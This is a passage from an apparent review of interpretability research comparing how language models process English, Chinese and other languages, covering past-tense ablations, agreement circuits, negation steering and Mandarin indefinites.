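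There is now better evidence that architecture alone does not explain similar representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared monolingual models that predict the next token, as GPT-2 does. Its similarity score is high when sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. For an English and a Chinese model of the same design, the score was 0.82 with correctly paired translations and 0.23 with the pairs shuffled. Shuffling leaves the architecture unchanged, so most of the similarity must come from what the sentences mean. Five larger models from different research groups gave a similar result, averaging 0.71 with correct pairs and 0.18 with shuffled ones.

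Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model can use another's representations. They took the English model's vector for "France" from a sentence about France's capital, rotated it with a mapping fitted on translated sentences, and inserted it into a German model processing a sentence about another country. This raised the German model's probability of "Paris" in 85% of such trials, against about 50% for random vectors. Across five target languages, including Chinese, the rate ranged from 66% to 85%. The paper calls this flipping the prediction, but the measure counts any rise in probability. The same technique could be used on IOI by moving the output of GPT-2's S-inhibition heads into CPM and checking whether CPM's name movers respond.

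Zhou and colleagues checked their training text for English and found at most 0.1% in the non-English corpora of their main analysis. Zhang and colleagues report no such check for CPM, so it is uncertain how much English, if any, its training text contained.

Even when models converge on the same roles, language may influence which components fill them. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other first languages, from German to Japanese. Training included English from the start or added it after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 steps. In each model, they identified the 5% of neurons in each component that responded most reliably to grammatical English sentences over ungrammatical ones. They then counted how many of these neurons each pair of models shared, correcting for the overlap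 between untrained models with the same random seeds.

When both languages were present from the start, the overlap in English grammar neurons between two models was not significantly related to how similar their first languages were in syntax. When English came later, models with more similar first languages shared more of these neurons, with correlations between syntactic distance and overlap of about −0.23 to −0.26. The correlation reached −0.37 when a translation into the first language preceded each English sentence. It was −0.01 and not significant in comparison models without a first language, so the pattern seems to come from the earlier training.

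These correlations are modest, and switching off the selected neurons lowered grammatical accuracy by at most 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. Issam and colleagues did not study IOI, and none of their models had Chinese as its first language. They studied which neurons a model uses for English after learning another language, so their result doesn't show whether an English-only and a Chinese-only model would develop the same heads.

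## Past tense and verb agreement, where the languages differ

In IOI, the correct answer is a name that already appears in the prompt, in both English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues also studied the past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not, to see what a model does when the languages require different operations.

The correct next word after the English prompt "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" is "walked". The Chinese prompt 现在我走。昨天我也 has the same words in the same order, but the correct next word is 走 ("walk"), unchanged from the first sentence. A reversed version starts with yesterday and ends with now.

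The researchers took their verbs from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and kept only those with a regular past tense. After translation and a check by native speakers, they had 62 verbs that are single tokens in both languages.

BLOOM ranked the correct verb first for 50 of the 62 verbs in English but only 8 in Chinese, so the researchers switched to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, which did so for 36 in English and 16 in Chinese. Qwen rarely got the English tense wrong. It scored the past form above the base form ("walked" above "walk", for example) for 60 of the 62 verbs, and when it was wrong, it usually ranked some other word above both.

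### What the ablations changed

Many heads in Qwen's early layers are often active in both languages. Head activity differs more between the languages in later layers, and in layers 19 and 20 almost no head is often active in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues then examined three groups of components, disabling each in turn by setting its output to zero.

The researchers found the first group, heads 19.4 and 19.5, with path patching. This worked only in English, because Chinese has no second verb form to put in a contrasting prompt. To find the second group, which they call copy heads, they measured how strongly each head's output raises the scores of verbs. Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 stood out.

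The third group consists of the FFNs in the last four layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that models often name capitals, capitalise words and form past tenses by adding a vector, typically from an FFN, to the residual stream.

| Disabled components | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | right verb barely moves; its present-tense form rises 83 ranks | right verb rises 5 ranks |
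| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | past-tense verbs fall 142 ranks; present-tense verbs fall 221 | verbs fall 202 ranks |
| FFNs in layers 20 to 23 | right verb comes first for 11 of 62 verbs, down from 36 | right verb comes first for 15 of 62 verbs, down from 16 |

The rank changes are averages, so a few verbs with large drops could account for much of them. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the effect of disabling random heads, which would show how much disruption to expect from any ablation.

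Heads 19.4 and 19.5 promote past-tense words such as "was" and "were", whatever the verb in the prompt. Without these heads, the present-tense form becomes the second most likely token, which supports the researchers' view that the heads make "walk" less likely when the answer is "walked". The researchers also call the heads "crucial for task completion" in English, which is too strong, because the right answer keeps nearly the same rank without them.

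The copy heads promote forms of the verb in the prompt and words similar to it in spelling or meaning, including antonyms. When Zhang and colleagues disabled these heads in English, the top predictions were still mostly past-tense verbs, but not the right ones. The copy heads therefore seem to supply the verb while other components supply its tense, although the researchers caution that the two are not fully separate.

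The FFNs have the clearest effect on the answers. In English the zero-rank rate fell from 58.06% to 17.74%, while in Chinese it stayed near 25%. English accuracy, measured by comparing only the past-tense and present-tense forms, fell from 97.44% to 47.44%, about chance.

Those two accuracies cannot come from 62 verbs, since 60 correct answers would give 96.77% and 61 would give 98.39%. They match 76 and 37 correct answers out of 78, so the researchers probably used a larger set of verbs, though the paper mentions no such set. The same figures already appear in the 2024 preprint by Zhang and colleagues. The mismatch makes the exact size of the effect less certain, but the zero-rank rates fit 62 verbs and show the same large drop.

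### A difference of language or of operation

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses language-specific components where a language needs them. But in the English task the model must find the verb and change its form, while in the Chinese task it only has to repeat the verb. A component that changes word forms would therefore matter only in the English task, even if it worked the same way in every language.

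An English task in which the verb doesn't change would separate the two explanations. In "Now I walk. Today I also", the answer is "walk". If disabling the last FFNs did little harm here, they would be changing the verb in the original task. If it did as much harm as before, they would be doing something more general for English. Verbs such as "put" and "cut" would also be a useful test, because the sentence could still call for the past tense but the verb would keep the same form. The study used only regular verbs, which excluded these.

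Besides changing the tense, the last FFNs may help keep the output in English. When the researchers disabled them in an English prompt whose answer was "visited", "visit" and "visits" moved up in the model's predictions, and so did 参观 and 访问, two Chinese words for "visit". That role would fit the earlier finding by Tang, Luo and colleagues that language-specific neurons are concentrated in the lowest and highest layers.

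Repeating a word and changing it can use different components even within one language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of ten words and had them write a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise altered the first. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the heads that copy single tokens stopped the model from repeating nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms and antonyms. Disabling the heads that copy the meanings of whole words stopped it from doing those tasks, but it could still repeat nonsense. The model could repeat ordinary English words with either set alone.

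The Chinese task can therefore use either route, but copying tokens alone cannot turn "walk" into "walked", so the circuits should differ somewhat whatever the languages. However, Feucht and colleagues did not test the past tense or Qwen. Qwen's three copy heads also matter in both tasks, so its two circuits overlap at least partly.

Qwen's poor Chinese performance also weakens the comparison. The model already fails on 46 of the 62 Chinese verbs, so disabling the last FFNs could remove at most 16 right answers. But this can't explain the whole contrast. The number of right answers dropped only from 16 to 15, whereas it would have dropped to about 5 if Chinese had lost the same share as English. The last FFNs clearly matter less for the Chinese task, even if the evidence comes from 16 verbs.

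The past-tense heads are harder to describe as English components. The words they promote most include Chinese verbs with 了, a marker of completed action, such as 进行了 ("done"). According to Zhang and colleagues, the heads still encode the past strongly when the input is Chinese. The heads may therefore represent past or completed action in both languages, even though the Chinese prompts don't require it because their answers are bare verbs. A Chinese task in which the right answer requires 了 would test this. The study could also have missed components used only for Chinese, since it applied path patching only to the English prompts.

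Work on other languages suggests that the mechanism for past tense need not be specific to English. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B using sparse autoencoders. These break a model's internal vectors into features that each tend to have one meaning. For each grammatical concept, the researchers identified the 32 features that most influenced a classifier in each language. The overlap between languages reached 50% for some concepts. One feature responded to the past tense in several languages.

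The researchers also changed the tense of translations by forcing a single feature to a value far outside its normal range. This did not always work and sometimes produced nonsense. They tried it with English, French, German and Turkish, which all mark the past on the verb. The result supports the idea that languages that inflect share a past-tense feature, but it doesn't show what such a feature does in Chinese.

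### A number signal that works in English and Spanish

Subject-verb agreement allows a fairer comparison, because English and Spanish both change the verb to match the subject. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied how Gemma 2B chooses between forms such as "has" and "have". The most important attention head in both languages was 13.7. Its output varies mainly along one direction in the residual stream, with singular subjects towards one end and plural ones towards the other.

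A single neuron in the FFN of the same layer responds to this signal. It raises the scores of "are" and "were" when the subject is plural, and of "is" and "has" when the subject is singular. It does the same for the corresponding Spanish verbs.

The researchers then took the direction they had found in English and added it to the output of head 13.7 on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction from sentences with plural subjects produced singular verbs, and most of the model's other top predictions stayed the same. The IOI comparison in BLOOM lacks this kind of evidence that a signal from one language changes the answer in the other.

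The circuits still differ at the end, where the FFN in layer 17 contributes more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons promotes plural verbs in several languages but not in English. The transfer was less complete in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, where the English direction reversed the model's choice for plural Spanish subjects but only weakened it for singular ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà warn that their result may not extend to other model families or more distant languages. Franco and colleagues' finding that some IOI signals are specific to one language is another reason for caution.

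### English with and without a verb ending

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models. English is especially informative because its present-tense verbs take an ending only in the third person singular ("he speaks"). This let the researchers compare verbs with and without an ending in the same language, which the past-tense study did not do.

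Their prompts have the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". A contrasting prompt ends in another pronoun, such as "I". The researchers ran the model on the contrasting prompt, replaced one head's output with that head's output from the original prompt, and measured the change in two ways.

**Target-logit recovery** is the average rise in the logit of the original prompt's answer y ("speaks"):

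$$M_{\text{target}} = \text{mean}\left(L_{\text{patched}}(y) - L_{\text{contrasting}}(y)\right)$$

**Minimal-pair recovery** considers the gap between the two verb forms. Let Δ be the average logit of "speaks" minus that of "speak". The measure is the share of the original gap that the head restores:

$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{contrasting}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{contrasting}}}$$

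Suppose the gap is 4 in the original prompt and −2 in the contrasting one. If replacing a head's output raises the gap from −2 to 1, the head restores 3 of the 6 points, a recovery of 0.5. Target-logit recovery can be used for Chinese because it needs only one answer, whereas minimal-pair recovery needs two different verb forms.

Gidi and colleagues scored every head in a model for each language, then correlated the sizes of these scores between languages. Among the 24 languages that inflect, the average correlation on minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pronouns. The correlations on target-logit recovery were lower and more variable.

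Correlations between inflecting and non-inflecting languages were lower still. The non-inflecting languages were Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Relatedness does not explain the split, because the last three are more closely related to English and German than to Chinese. English fell between the two groups. In all six models, its pattern of important heads was more like that of the inflecting languages when the contrast involved "he", which requires a verb ending, than when it involved only forms without an ending.

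This is good evidence that the operation matters as well as the language, but part of the shift could come from the measurement. If the answer is "speak" for both pronouns, replacing a head's output can restore very little. The scores may then be mostly noise, which lowers any correlation. The same applies to Chinese, and would help explain why the non-inflecting languages don't resemble each other much either. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that Chinese uses a different circuit.

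Gidi and colleagues also found that the important heads place about 29% of their attention on the pronoun in inflecting languages, compared with 18% in the others, which makes sense if the pronoun determines the verb's ending. But their study covers only attention heads, and the clearest contrast in the past-tense experiment was in the FFNs. The prompts also resemble entries in a grammar book, so the model may handle agreement differently in ordinary sentences.

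### Negation and its effects in Chinese

Chinese has no verb agreement, but it has negation, usually with 不 ("not") before the verb. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested whether a negation signal carries over between languages. They computed the average difference in a model's internal vectors between 150 negative English sentences and their positive counterparts. While the model translated a sentence, they added this difference to its vectors if the sentence was positive, or subtracted it if the sentence was negative.

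In three of the six models, the English direction added negation to at least 93% of the test sentences in each of the other three languages, including Chinese, and removed it from at least 88%. Random directions typically had no effect. On longer, more natural Chinese sentences, the rates for adding negation ranged from 63% to 95% across the three models tested. The models were translating from Chinese into English, so the experiments mainly show that they represent negation similarly when they read the two languages, and are weaker evidence of how they write Chinese.

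Even when languages share a representation of negation, words that depend on negation can behave differently. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (Tang, 2026) compares "any" with Mandarin question words such as 什么 ("what"), which can also mean "something". Negation permits both, as in "Tom didn't buy anything". "Perhaps Tom bought anything" is wrong in English, but its Mandarin counterpart with 什么 is natural.

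Eleven of the twelve models Tang tested passed a basic check, and all eleven showed this difference. In Mandarin, words such as "perhaps", "surely" and "apparently" raised the relative probability of the question words by 0.42 to 2.33 times as much as negation did. In English, the corresponding figures for "any" ranged from −0.26 to 0.15. The models evidently did not just apply the English rule to Mandarin.

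Tang then looked for a direction that separates sentences where "any" is allowed from those where it isn't, and removed it from the residual stream at every layer. In all eleven models, this weakened the effect of English negation on "any" more than removing random directions did. It weakened the effect of Mandarin negation on the question words in only four.

A direction derived from Mandarin itself worked on Mandarin in only seven of the eleven models, so the method can't be used to determine whether the languages share a signal in the other four. The English direction carried over to Mandarin in four of the seven, which makes the result less one-sided than four out of eleven suggests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the only one of these four in which the English direction weakened the effects of negation and of words like "perhaps" to a similar degree. Tang also switched to a measure that included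 the rest of the sentence after examining the first model, and the measure originally planned gave no clear answer. The finding that the models behave differently in English and Mandarin is therefore well supported, but how far the underlying signals differ remains uncertain.
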